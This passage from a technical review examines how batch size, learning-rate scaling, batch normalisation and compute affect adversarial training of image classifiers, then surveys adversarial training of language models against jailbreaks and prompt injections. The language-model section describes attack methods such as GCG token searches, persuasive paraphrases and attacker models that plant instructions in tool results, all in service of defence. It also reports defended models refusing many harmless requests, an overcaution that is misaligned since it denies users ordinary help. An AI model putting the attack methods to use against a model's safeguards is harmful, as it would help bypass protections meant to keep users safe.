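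Results on CIFAR-10 also conflict, even with similar networks. When Gowal and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 and kept the learning rate at 0.1, robust accuracy hardly changed. When Pang and colleagues made the same change, the robust accuracy of their WideResNet fell by 3.7 points. Enlarging the batch alone can therefore lower robustness, but it doesn't always. The training schedules also differed. Gowal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and first lowered the learning rate halfway through, while Pang and colleagues trained for 110 and first lowered it at epoch 100. Nobody appears to have tested whether this explains the conflicting results.

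At a batch size of 512, Gowal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.2 and improved on their default, whereas Pang and colleagues tried 0.1 and 0.4 and did worse than their own default with both. The best rate may lie between 0.1 and 0.4. If so, the linear scaling rule sets the rate too high, because it raises 0.1 at a batch size of 128 to 0.4 at 512. The rule can also fail completely at very large batches. In ordinary training with batches of 10,000 or more, Yao and colleagues found that it left their CIFAR-10 network at 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing.

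The test attack could also affect these comparisons. Pang and colleagues measured the batch-size effect only with PGD-10, and they used the same attack to select each model's best checkpoint. At a batch size of 128, their WideResNet scored 56.60% under PGD-10 but 52.19% under AutoAttack. The six-point loss is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the one-point loss that remained after scaling might grow or disappear under a stronger attack. Gowal and colleagues used a more reliable test, which came within 0.06 points of the AutoAttack results for two published models.

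Existing recipes may also favour small batches. Pang and colleagues list the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10, of which eleven used a batch size of 128 and none used more than 256. Researchers therefore chose learning rates, weight decay and schedules that worked at those sizes. These settings can matter more than batch size. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, a larger loss than in any of the adversarial batch-size experiments above.

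The experiments support the view that robustness peaks within a range of batch sizes rather than falling steadily as batches grow. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, the best batch size was 128 in one paper and 512 in another. With 500,000 extra images, it was at least 1,024, and on ImageNet it was around 1,024 to 2,048. The best range seems to move upwards with more data, although these experiments also differ in network, attack and schedule. None of the published sweeps tuned the learning rate separately for every batch size, so large batches could lower robustness by less than the measured amount.

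## Why can a large batch cost robustness, and what corrects it?

Enlarging the batch without changing other settings reduces the number of weight updates, makes each gradient less random and can change the statistics that batch normalisation uses. Any of these could lower robustness. The smaller number of updates does not explain the whole loss. On ImageNet, Zhang, Lu and colleagues recovered 78% of the robust accuracy lost at a batch size of 3,072 by adjusting the size of each layer's updates, with few or no extra updates.

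### Fewer updates

A 30-epoch run on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images makes 75,000 updates at a batch size of 512 but only 12,500 at 3,072. If the learning rate stays the same and the gradients are of similar size, the weights move about a sixth as far, so the model may simply be undertrained.

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) attributed the lower test accuracy of large-batch models in ordinary training to the small number of updates rather than to the batch size. They eliminated the gap by changing the training schedule.

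Too few updates can also lower robustness in adversarial training when the batch size stays the same. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with extra data and a batch size of 1,024. It reached 58.41% robust accuracy after about 19,500 updates, 57.37% after half as many and 53.20% after a quarter as many. The shorter runs also trained on fewer images, which may account for part of the drop.

But a low update count does not always hurt. Without the extra data and with a scaled learning rate, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 lowered robustness by only 0.2 points, even though it cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. Two other runs made about 19,500 updates each, assuming that the batch-size tests used the paper's standard 200 epochs. A batch of 128 for 50 epochs gave 47.25%, and a batch of 512 for 200 epochs gave 51.68%. The larger-batch run did much better, although it also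 processed four times as many images and used twice the learning rate.

### Less gradient noise

A batch gradient estimates the gradient over the whole dataset, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size. At a batch size of 3,072, the error is about 41% of what it is at 512.

Suppose an epoch covers N examples with batch size B and learning rate η. Let g be the average gradient and σ the typical distance of one example's gradient from that average, and suppose that both stay roughly constant over the epoch. Each of the N/B updates then moves the weights by ηg, plus a random error of about ησ/√B. The random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of updates:

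$$\text{distance} \approx N\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\|g\|, \qquad \text{random spread} \approx \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\eta}{B}\,\sigma$$

Both quantities depend on η/B. A batch six times larger reduces both to a sixth, and a learning rate six times higher restores both. We therefore can't tell from most batch-size experiments, or from the success of learning-rate scaling, whether the problem is undertraining or a lack of noise.

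*Enhance Diffusion to Improve Robust Generalization* (2023) derives a similar result for adversarial training. According to its theorem, robustness on new images should improve as the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) rises. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy increased strongly with the learning rate. Lowering the batch size should have the same effect, but the paper describes this as too slow, given how long adversarial training already takes.

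### Sharper minima

Noise may help by moving the weights out of sharp minima, where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and into flatter ones. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Moving the weights a distance r in the most curved direction adds about λr²/2 to the loss.

Yao and colleagues measured λ for the ordinarily trained networks that became less resistant to FGSM as the batch grew. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian without storing the full matrix. The table shows results on test images for their small CIFAR-10 network, including the same curvature measure for changes to the input.

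| Batch size | Curvature in the weights | Curvature in the input | Accuracy under FGSM (limit 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32.8 | 200.7 | 30.38% |
| 128 | 137.5 | 128.1 | 25.20% |
| 512 | 885.6 | 100.0 | 12.94% |
| 2,048 | 3,769 | 240.2 | 3.77% |

A weight change of length 0.01 in the most curved direction would add about 0.002 to the loss at a batch size of 16 and 0.19 at 2,048. The next 19 eigenvalues were also larger with large batches, so the loss curved more sharply in other directions too.

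However, an attacker changes the input, not the weights. Zimmer and Karame found that curvature in the weights and curvature in the input rose together when they varied the learning rate. But in the table above, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 increased curvature in the weights 27-fold and halved curvature in the input, yet accuracy under attack fell by more than half. In a second CIFAR-10 network, raising the batch size from 256 to 2,048 increased curvature in the weights elevenfold and lowered curvature in the input by 63%, and robustness still fell. Higher curvature in the weights may therefore accompany large-batch training without being what makes the model easier to attack.

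Another objection is that the same network can have different sharpness values. In a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes neither the outputs nor the robustness. But it quadruples the curvature in the second of the two layers. Yao and colleagues reply that such rescaling doesn't occur when only the training settings of one model change. That rules out deliberate rescaling, but runs with different numbers of updates could still end with weights of different sizes. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) describes the link between sharpness and the weaker test results of large batches as possible but not conclusive.

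Zimmer and Karame use smoothness to explain why batch size has opposite effects on different attacks. A less smooth model's gradients align less well with those of an attacker's substitute models, so transfer attacks succeed less often. But smaller perturbations are enough to make it misclassify inputs, which helps an attacker who can query it directly.

For adversarial training itself, *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) compared batches of 64, 128 and 256. In its analysis, gradient noise keeps the weights spread over a region around a minimum. With large batches, that region shrinks quickly, especially after the learning rate drops, and the bound on robust error gets worse. In a WideResNet-34-10, robust test loss and curvature both rose after such a drop. This also links sharpness to robust overfitting, but only as a correlation, and the analysis relies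 on approximations.

### Batch normalisation

During training, batch normalisation subtracts the current batch's mean from each channel of a layer and divides by the batch's standard deviation for that channel. At test time it uses running averages saved during training. Each GPU usually computes its own training statistics, so their precision depends on the number of images per GPU.

That number stayed the same in the ImageNet experiments of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, where each GPU held about 85 images whether 6 GPUs shared a batch of 512 or 36 shared a batch of 3,072. Batch normalisation therefore can't explain the loss of robustness.

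Gowal and colleagues split each batch over 32 TPU cores, so each core got four images from a batch of 128 and sixteen from a batch of 512. Unless the cores pooled their batch-normalization statistics, better estimates of those statistics could be part of the reason that a batch of 512 did better than one of 128.

The batch statistics also affect the attack. Gowal and colleagues note that adversarial training commonly recomputes them at every attack step. Perturbing one image then changes how the others are normalised, and the finished examples are suited to that batch's statistics rather than the running averages used at test time. Xie and Yuille found that the batch statistics and running averages still differed late in training, mainly in the variance. When they used the running averages for the last ten epochs, robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2% with no extra training time.

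Mixing original and attacked images in a batch can reduce robustness much more, which Xie and Yuille attributed to the two kinds of image sharing batch normalisation statistics. They tested this explanation with two versions of ResNet-152. One used the same filters for all images but separate batch normalisation for original and attacked images. The other used group normalisation, which computes statistics within each image and so doesn't depend on the batch.

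| Training images | Normalisation | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | Shared | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | Shared | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Both | Separate, attacked set at test time | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Both | Group | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

Two quite different changes removed nearly all of the damage, which is good evidence that shared statistics caused it. The shared mixture would have ranked first if PGD-10 had been the only test. With separate normalisation, the user has to choose which statistics to use at test time without knowing whether an image has been attacked. The same network reached 79.3% on unaltered images with the statistics for original images, so the choice is between accuracy and robustness.

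These experiments used a perturbation limit of 16/255. At 8/255, a model trained on the mixture with shared statistics kept its robustness to strong attacks. Xie and Yuille suggest that smaller perturbations make clean and adversarial images similar enough to share one set of statistics.

Hoffer and colleagues introduced Ghost Batch Normalization, which computes statistics over small groups within a large batch held on one device. In ordinary training, this narrowed the large-batch gap without extra updates. Data-parallel training usually has a similar effect by default.

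### Scaling the learning rate

The linear scaling rule treats one large update as a replacement for several small ones. Six updates with gradients g₁, …, g₆ and learning rate η subtract η(g₁ + … + g₆) from the weights. If the gradient hardly changes as the weights move, one update at learning rate 6η on the combined batch has nearly the same effect. For the ImageNet runs, the rule would raise a learning rate of 0.1 at batch size 512 to 0.6 at batch size 3,072.

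The approximation fails when the gradient changes quickly, as it does early in training. Warm-up addresses this by starting with a low learning rate and raising it over the first few epochs. For initial rates above 0.2, Zhang, Lu and colleagues used five warm-up epochs. To reach 0.4, the rates in those epochs would be 0.08, 0.16, 0.24, 0.32 and 0.4. The warm-up epochs may have been in addition to the usual 30.

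The curvature of the loss also limits the learning rate, even with warm-up. Plain gradient descent overshoots by more at every step when the learning rate exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the curvature. A rate of 0.1 is therefore stable up to a curvature of 20, but a rate of 0.6 only up to 3.3.

*Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) shows that the scaling recipe stops working at very large batch sizes for one network, SqueezeNext, with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. At a batch size of 2,048, the recipe raised accuracy from 83.17% to 90.44%, close to the 92.02% reached at 128. At 8,192 it added only about a point, and at 16,384 it lowered accuracy from 47.84% to 32.57%. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) also cites evidence that such rules do not hold for every problem or batch size.

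### More epochs or more data

Training for longer restores the missing updates but loses the time saved. A batch of 3,072 needs 180 epochs to make 75,000 updates. On the slow network of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, a PGD epoch took 1,960 seconds on 36 GPUs, so 180 epochs would take 98 hours, compared with 50 hours for the original run on 6 GPUs. Even on their fast network, the run would take about 54 hours. Longer training also gives robust overfitting more time to develop.

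Extra data allows more updates without repeating the same images as often. With 500,000 additional images, CIFAR-10 training at a batch size of 1,536 makes 358 updates per epoch, close to the 391 made with the standard dataset at a batch size of 128. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra data made up for much of the robustness lost to a large batch in their experiments.

This remedy has limits. They also trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged dataset with a batch of 24,576, which allows only about 2,200 updates in 100 epochs. It reached 45.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.5 points below the ResNet-18 that Zhan and colleagues trained with a batch of 128 and no extra data. The two recipes differ in other ways, but a tenfold increase in data should normally give a clear advantage.

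### A separate step size for each layer

A single learning rate can be too low for one layer and too high for another. The layerwise adaptive learning rate instead ties each layer's step to the size of its weights:

$$\theta_{t+1,i} = \theta_{t,i} - \eta_t\,\tau\big(\|\theta_{t,i}\|_2\big)\,\frac{u_{t,i}}{\|u_{t,i}\|_2}, \qquad \tau(z) = \min\{\max\{z,\, c_l\},\, c_u\}$$

- θ with subscripts t and i stands for the weights of layer i after t updates, and the double bars give a vector's length.
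- u is the direction that the underlying optimiser proposes for that layer. Dividing it by its own length leaves a direction of length 1.
- ηₜ is the learning rate shared by all layers.
- τ returns the length of the layer's weights, kept between a lower limit c_l and an upper limit c_u. Zhang, Lu and colleagues set these to 0 and 10.

A layer whose weights have a length below 10 therefore moves by a fixed fraction, ηₜ, of that length. For example, a network might have two layers, the first with weights of length 8 and a gradient of length 0.08, and the second with weights of length 0.5 and a gradient of length 1.

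| Rule | Step in layer 1 | Step in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One rate of 0.1 | 0.008 (0.1% of the weights) | 0.1 (20%) |
| One rate of 0.6 | 0.048 (0.6%) | 0.6 (120%) |
| Layerwise, rate 0.02 | 0.16 (2%) | 0.01 (2%) |

Scaling the learning rate linearly from 0.1 to 0.6 would move the second layer's weights by more than their own length in one update, while the first layer's would still barely move. The layerwise rule moves both by 2% of their length. If the first layer's weights had length 40, the upper limit would cap the length used in the rule at 10, giving a step of 0.2, or 0.5% of their actual length. Because the step size doesn't depend on the length of u, steps don't shrink as the gradient does, so training relies on lowering ηₜ to settle.

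Zhang, Lu and colleagues used LAMB, which combines this rule with the Adam optimiser. Adam's proposed direction is a running average of recent gradients, with each component divided by its typical recent size. The table compares the corrected runs at batch size 3,072 with the standard runs at 512, all on ImageNet.

| Attack and batch size | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
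| PGD, 512 | 62.70% | 40.38% | 37.46% |
| PGD, 3,072 corrected | 63.75% | 38.45% | 36.04% |
| FGSM, 512 | 58.99% | 40.78% | 37.18% |
| FGSM, 3,072 corrected | 58.02% | 40.27% | 36.02% |

With the correction, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.4 points for PGD training and 1.2 for FGSM, compared with 6.5 and 5.0 without it. For PGD, the corrected run's final accuracy on unaltered images was a point higher than with a batch size of 512.

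The layerwise rule may not explain the whole result, because the change of optimiser and the tuning of the initial learning rate could also have contributed. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared their method with the large-batch gradient descent that Xie and colleagues had used, and found that their method lost less accuracy as they added machines. But Xie and Yuille reached a batch of 8,192 with almost no loss and report using only gradient descent with momentum, so large batches don't always need the layerwise rule.

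### Adversarial examples as an aid to large batches

Yao and colleagues found in their Hessian study that adversarial training kept the weights in flatter regions. If sharp minima cause the problems of large batches, adversarial examples might therefore help even when robustness isn't the goal. *Large Batch Size Training of Neural Networks with Adversarial Training* tests this with a batch that grows during training:

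1. Training starts with a small batch, part of which consists of FGSM examples.
2. After each epoch, the program estimates the largest Hessian eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue has fallen far enough, or a set number of epochs has passed, the program multiplies the batch size and learning rate by the same factor and reduces the share of FGSM examples.
4. Late in training, it stops using FGSM examples altogether.

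On ImageNet, the batch size grew from 256 to up to 16,384. A ResNet-18 reached 70.24% accuracy on unaltered images in 66,393 updates, compared with 70.46% in 450,000 updates using a fixed batch size of 256. Training time fell from 34.7 hours to 8.2 hours, including the time spent estimating curvature.

The adversarial examples contributed little to this result. Without them, the same growing schedule reached 70.15% in the same number of updates. For SqueezeNext on CIFAR-10, average accuracy over seven maximum batch sizes was 91.83% with or without them. The paper reports gains of up to one point on other networks, but most of the benefit came from growing the batch. It measured accuracy only on unaltered images, so it did not test whether a growing batch preserves robustness.

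Liu and colleagues also used Concurrent Adversarial Learning in ordinary large-batch training, where it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.6 points to 2.7 at a batch size of 96K.

### Separating batch size from update count

An experiment that separates the two would vary them independently. For ImageNet, it needs four kinds of run:

| Batch size | 12,500 updates | 75,000 updates |
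|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 epochs | 30 epochs |
| 3,072 | 30 epochs | 180 epochs |

The usual comparison uses only the two 30-epoch runs, which differ in both the number of updates and the amount of gradient noise. If both batch sizes gave equal robustness after 75,000 updates, the missing updates would explain the lost robustness. If the larger batch still did worse, lower noise would be a more likely cause. Each run would need its own tuned learning rate, the same number of images per GPU and several random seeds. Checkpoints would also need to be chosen on held-out images, since the larger batch's 180 epochs could cause robust overfitting. Even with equal updates, the larger batch would still process six times as many images.

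*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) used 9,765 updates at every batch size in ordinary training. Test accuracy at first improved as batches grew, but could fall at very large sizes. Since the runs with very large batches made as many updates as the others and processed more images, the fall supports the view that gradient noise is useful in itself.

No one appears to have published the equivalent test for adversarial training in 2025 or 2026. Zimmer and Karame's 2025 experiments come closest in their range of batch sizes, but they used ordinary training and capped the number of epochs, so larger batches again meant fewer updates.

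## How is the work arranged for language models?

In 2024, the R2D2 method used 128 GPU-hours on A100s to train a language model with 7 billion weights to resist attacks. In 2025, MixAT gave broader protection in eight GPU-hours. R2D2 searches over words and tests hundreds of candidate texts at each step, which GPUs can do in parallel. MixAT mostly adjusts the vectors that represent words inside the model. Those adjustments must run one after another, as in PGD, but they need less than a hundredth of the computation. In several systems from 2026, a second language model writes the attacks, in one case on separate machines.

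### From pixels to words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Adversarial training usually targets either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is wording that gets the model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while doing a task. In the methods below for training against jailbreaks, the attack searches for an input that makes a particular harmful reply more likely. The weight update then makes that reply less likely and a refusal more likely. Most methods also train on ordinary conversations, because otherwise the model can learn to refuse everything.

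Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't be changed slightly, only replaced with another token. The gradient therefore gives only a rough idea of which replacements might help, and the program has to test them. The most common search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023. Each GCG step runs one forward and backward pass, followed by forward passes on about 512 candidate texts.

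The candidates don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process them in large batches, or several GPUs can share them. With unlimited hardware, five GCG steps would take about as long as 15 single passes in sequence, fewer than the 20 in a ten-step PGD attack. But the five steps contain 2,570 passes in total, and a few texts are enough to keep a GPU busy when the model has billions of weights. On fixed hardware, the running time therefore depends more on the total number of passes than on how many must run in sequence. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG took 20 minutes on an A100 to produce one attack text for a 7-billion-weight model.

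### A pool of attack texts

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in the same paper, avoids starting each search from nothing. It keeps a pool of 180 attack texts throughout training. For each update, the program:

1. draws eight texts at random from the pool;
2. refines each one with five GCG steps against the current weights;
3. updates the model on the refined texts and on ordinary conversations.

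After every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the texts varied.

About 22 updates pass between a text's turns, so it is out of date when the program draws it. The five new steps then adapt it to the current model, much as ATTA does for images. Mazeika and colleagues credit the idea to research on fast adversarial training, including the "free" method. If a full attack takes 500 steps, a common setting in tests, refining a text for five steps cuts the search from 20 minutes to about 12 seconds.

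The run made 500 updates in 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded against the trained model on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of similar size with ordinary safety training. Protection was weaker against attacks unlike GCG, such as having another language model rewrite the request.

### Attacks on word vectors

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, changed the words' vectors instead of the words themselves. Vectors can change by small amounts, so ordinary PGD works. For each text, their method, CAT, takes ten steps, which require ten forward and ten backward passes, while R2D2 requires 2,565 forward and five backward passes.

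The altered vectors usually match no real words, so users couldn't type them. The training is useful only if resistance to them carries over to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights and found large gains against several text attacks, though one rewriting attack still often succeeded on two of the models. Fine-tuning without the attack gave no gain. On the one model where they compared the two, training with a one-step attack gave similar robustness to training with a ten-step attack, but slightly worse general performance.

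*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model and proves a bound on its error under text attacks. The bound falls as the permitted change to the vectors grows.

The size of the saving is less certain. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that CAPO, a variant of CAT that needs no ordinary conversations, takes 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over the whole of training. Their count assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, but *HarmBench* gives 500. With 500 updates and eight refined texts per update, R2D2's search takes about 10 million passes instead of 166 million, and the factor falls to about 19. If each of the eight GPUs refined eight texts, the factor would be about 150. Measured times suggest a smaller saving. Retraining a model with CAT for the MixAT paper took 13.3 A100-hours, about a tenth of R2D2's 128.

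Training on word-vector attacks can also fail to protect a model against text attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* compares methods on language models that classify text. On film reviews, CAT cut GCG's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 8%, while a version of R2D2 cut it only to 58% and used 20 times as much computation per step. R2D2 did better on a task called PasswordMatch, where inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long and the attack adds ten more. There it lowered GCG's success rate against a smaller model from 92% to 4%. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the values in a middle layer instead of the word vectors, lowered it only to 88%. A lab that expects attack text about as long as the input may therefore still need to train with a search over words.

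### Combining words and vectors

*MixAT* (2025) applies the vector attack to harmful requests that another language model has paraphrased in persuasive styles. The paraphrasing costs less than a dollar per run. PGD starts from the vectors of a paraphrase in about half of the batches and from those of the plain request in the rest. A paraphrase gives the attack a starting point that vector changes alone might not reach, and producing it doesn't require a GCG search.

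The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. The "any attack" column gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one tested attack worked, counting a direct request as an attack. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Training | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | GCG success | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
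| R2D2 | 8 A100s, 16 h | 128 | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 2 A100s, 6 h 40 min | 13.3 | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 2 A100s, 4 h | 8.0 | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200, 16 h | 16.0 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training with R2D2 stopped GCG completely, but other attacks still succeeded on most harmful requests, and the model refused two-thirds of harmless ones. MixAT did much better on both measures, although the model trained with it still refused about a quarter of harmless requests.

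MixAT uses less GPU time than CAT only because it makes 300 updates instead of 760. Each MixAT update takes about 50% more GPU time than a CAT update. CAT probably didn't need 760 updates, though. With 300, it let at least one attack through on 75.0% of requests, compared with 67.5% for the full schedule, a difference well within the noise.

Adding GCG, which searches over words, increased training time on one H200 from about 2 hours to 16, even though only a tenth of the training samples used it, with 100 steps each.

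Preparing all the attacks in advance would remove the search from the training loop, but it makes the trained model less robust. When *MixAT* generated every attack against the original model, the "any attack" rate roughly doubled, reaching 25% for Zephyr-7B and 52.5% for Llama3-8B. Attacks prepared this way become outdated as the model learns.

The method also worked on larger models. Training Qwen2.5-32B took 5 hours 15 minutes on two H200s, and the "any attack" rate fell from 100% to 7.5%. But the share of harmless requests it answered also fell, from 98.8% to 47.2%, so part of the protection may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

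These success rates are noisy, especially for partly robust models. Three repeats of the same tests on one CAT model gave "any attack" rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. The two papers also give opposite rankings of CAT and R2D2 on Zephyr-7B against PAIR, a rewriting attack. Xhonneux and colleagues measured success rates of 10% against CAT and 40% against R2D2, while *MixAT* reports 42.5% and 7.5% for the released models. More test requests would reduce the noise, but running GCG on 240 requests would take six days on an A100 for each model, 18 times as long as training with MixAT.

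### Fitting the model in memory

Updating every weight with mixed precision and the Adam optimiser commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and the 32-bit master copy and Adam's two running averages take the other twelve. For 7 billion weights that is 112 GB, more than an A100 holds, before counting the intermediate values stored for the backward pass.

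CAT and MixAT freeze the original weights and train low-rank adapters, so only the adapters need gradients and optimiser state. They also store the frozen weights in 4 bits each, which takes about 3.5 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model instead of 14 GB at 16 bits. MixAT still needed 47 GB for Zephyr-7B, probably mostly for intermediate values.

Adapters save much less time than memory, because the gradient still has to travel back through the frozen network. For a model with N weights and a text of T tokens, a forward pass takes about 2NT operations. A backward pass takes another 2NT if it computes only input gradients and 4NT if it also computes gradients for all the weights. CAT makes k attack steps, then updates the adapters on both the original and the attacked text:

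$$C \approx \underbrace{4kNT}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{8NT}_{\text{update}}$$

With k = 10, the total is 48NT, and the attack accounts for 83% of it. Training all the weights instead of only the adapters would raise the update to 12NT and the total to 52NT, so adapters save only about 8% of the computation.

To save more, a method has to reduce the resources the attack uses. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from some of its layers, and trains fewer than 0.03% of the weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, in BF16 on H200s, peak memory fell from 56.4 GB with LAT to 14.8 GB, while time fell by only 13%. The method also lost some protection on film reviews, where GCG succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 15% of the time, compared with 2% for LAT. Removing half of the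 neurons instead of a quarter raised GCG's success rate against a model smaller than Llama-3.1-8B from 33% to 89%, because attacks computed on the reduced copy no longer worked well on the full model.

Storing weights in 4 bits does not appear to harm robustness. With MixAT, models trained with and without 4-bit weights both had an "any attack" rate of 15% when they ran in 4 bits. When the model trained without 4-bit weights also ran without them, its rate rose to 22.5%, a difference of three requests out of 40. *MixAT* gives no results for models trained in 4 bits and then run at higher precision, so a lab planning to do that should test the final version.

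Longer texts need more memory for intermediate values, and searches over words must process the whole text for every candidate. Short attack texts may be enough for training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the length of attack a model can resist grows with the square of the attack length used in training. Doubling the length of the training attacks would then protect against attacks four times as long.

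Models that use tools need to handle much longer texts, because they read web pages, emails and the results of earlier actions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, fine-tuned all the weights of a 9-billion-weight model on texts of up to 16,384 tokens, compared with 512 in the film-review experiments. They used BF16 and split the weights, gradients and optimiser state over 16 GPUs. At 16 bytes per weight, these take up about 9 GB on each GPU. Each GPU processed one text at a time.

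### Language models as attackers

That fine-tuning was the last stage of a system in which two copies of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, learn by playing against each other. The attacker plants instructions in the results that tools return, and the defender tries to finish the user's task without following them. Both learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The system runs on seven machines with eight GPUs each:

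- Eight GPUs update the attacker.
- Eight GPUs update the defender.
- Forty GPUs run the two models against each other to produce training data.

The three groups work asynchronously, as in the queue that Bhat and colleagues built for MNIST. The trainers reject data from a model more than one version old. Generation gets 2.5 times as many GPUs as training, probably because a model writes one token at a time and a single task can take the defender up to 20 turns. Sixteen of the 40 GPUs run earlier versions of the two models, so that neither learns to beat only its latest opponent. This pool of past attackers and defenders is similar to R2D2's pool of texts.

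Joint training cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 25.8%, and fine-tuning then cut it to 0.2%. The fine-tuning used 5,760 examples, most of which show stronger models completing tasks safely under attack. The share of tasks that the model completed safely rose from 39.6% to 54.8% after joint training and to 76.2% after fine-tuning. Joint training, the asynchronous stage, used the most GPUs at once but gave the smaller gain, although it also produced the attackers for the fine-tuning data. The test attacker came from joint training too, so 0.2% may be too optimistic for unfamiliar attacks. The paper doesn't report the total training time.

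Other systems use simpler arrangements. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the attacker and defender take turns training while the other is frozen. This gives each a fixed opponent during its turn but prevents them from training in parallel. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training took 44–48% longer with newly generated attacks than with a fixed set. That increase is small compared with that of PGD-10 on images, partly because reinforcement learning already spends time generating replies.

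The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained against several defenders at once. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that it used roughly as much compute in total as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red can query a defender several times and revise its attack after each reply. In an experiment with another attacker model, attempts revised in sequence succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened as the number grew. Independent attempts can run in parallel, but each revision has to wait for the previous reply, so the strongest attacks again require a series of steps that extra GPUs can't shorten.

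OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. In a test of prompt injections, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, and its success rate had fallen with each successive model. On harder attacks and types of task left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts.

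## What could university labs train as a result?

In 2020, Wong and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet classifier in half a day on four desktop GPUs, which is within reach of many university labs. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time. Universities and a national laboratory also produced some of the most robust models of 2023 and 2024, but those projects needed far more computation than four GPUs can do in a few days. They also used released models, donated computing or hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

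### The hardware behind published models

Companies were involved in the first large runs, in 2016 and 2018. Kurakin and colleagues worked mainly at Google, and Xie and colleagues worked at Johns Hopkins University and Facebook.

Later records came from public institutions. The usual leaderboard is RobustBench, which is public and ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), from the University of Tübingen, reached 57.3% on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, Santa Cruz, raised the ImageNet record from 59.6% to 71.0% with a method called AdvXL. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues,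 2024), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71%. These were records at publication, and later entries may have overtaken them.

| Work | Model and data | Institution | Hardware | Time or computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | MIT | 1 RTX 2080 Ti (2020 rerun) | 83 hours |
| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | ResNet-152, ImageNet | Johns Hopkins, Facebook | 128 V100s | 52 hours |
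| Wong and colleagues, 2020 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Carnegie Mellon, Bosch | 4 RTX 2080 Tis | 12 hours |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | ConvNeXts and ViTs, ImageNet | Tübingen | 8 A100s | About 20,000 GPU-hours for the whole study |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ViT-g, web images | UC Santa Cruz | Donated computing | Thousands of device-days (rough scale) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 and synthetic images | Lawrence Livermore | Cluster with a 12-hour job limit | Over 10²¹ operations |
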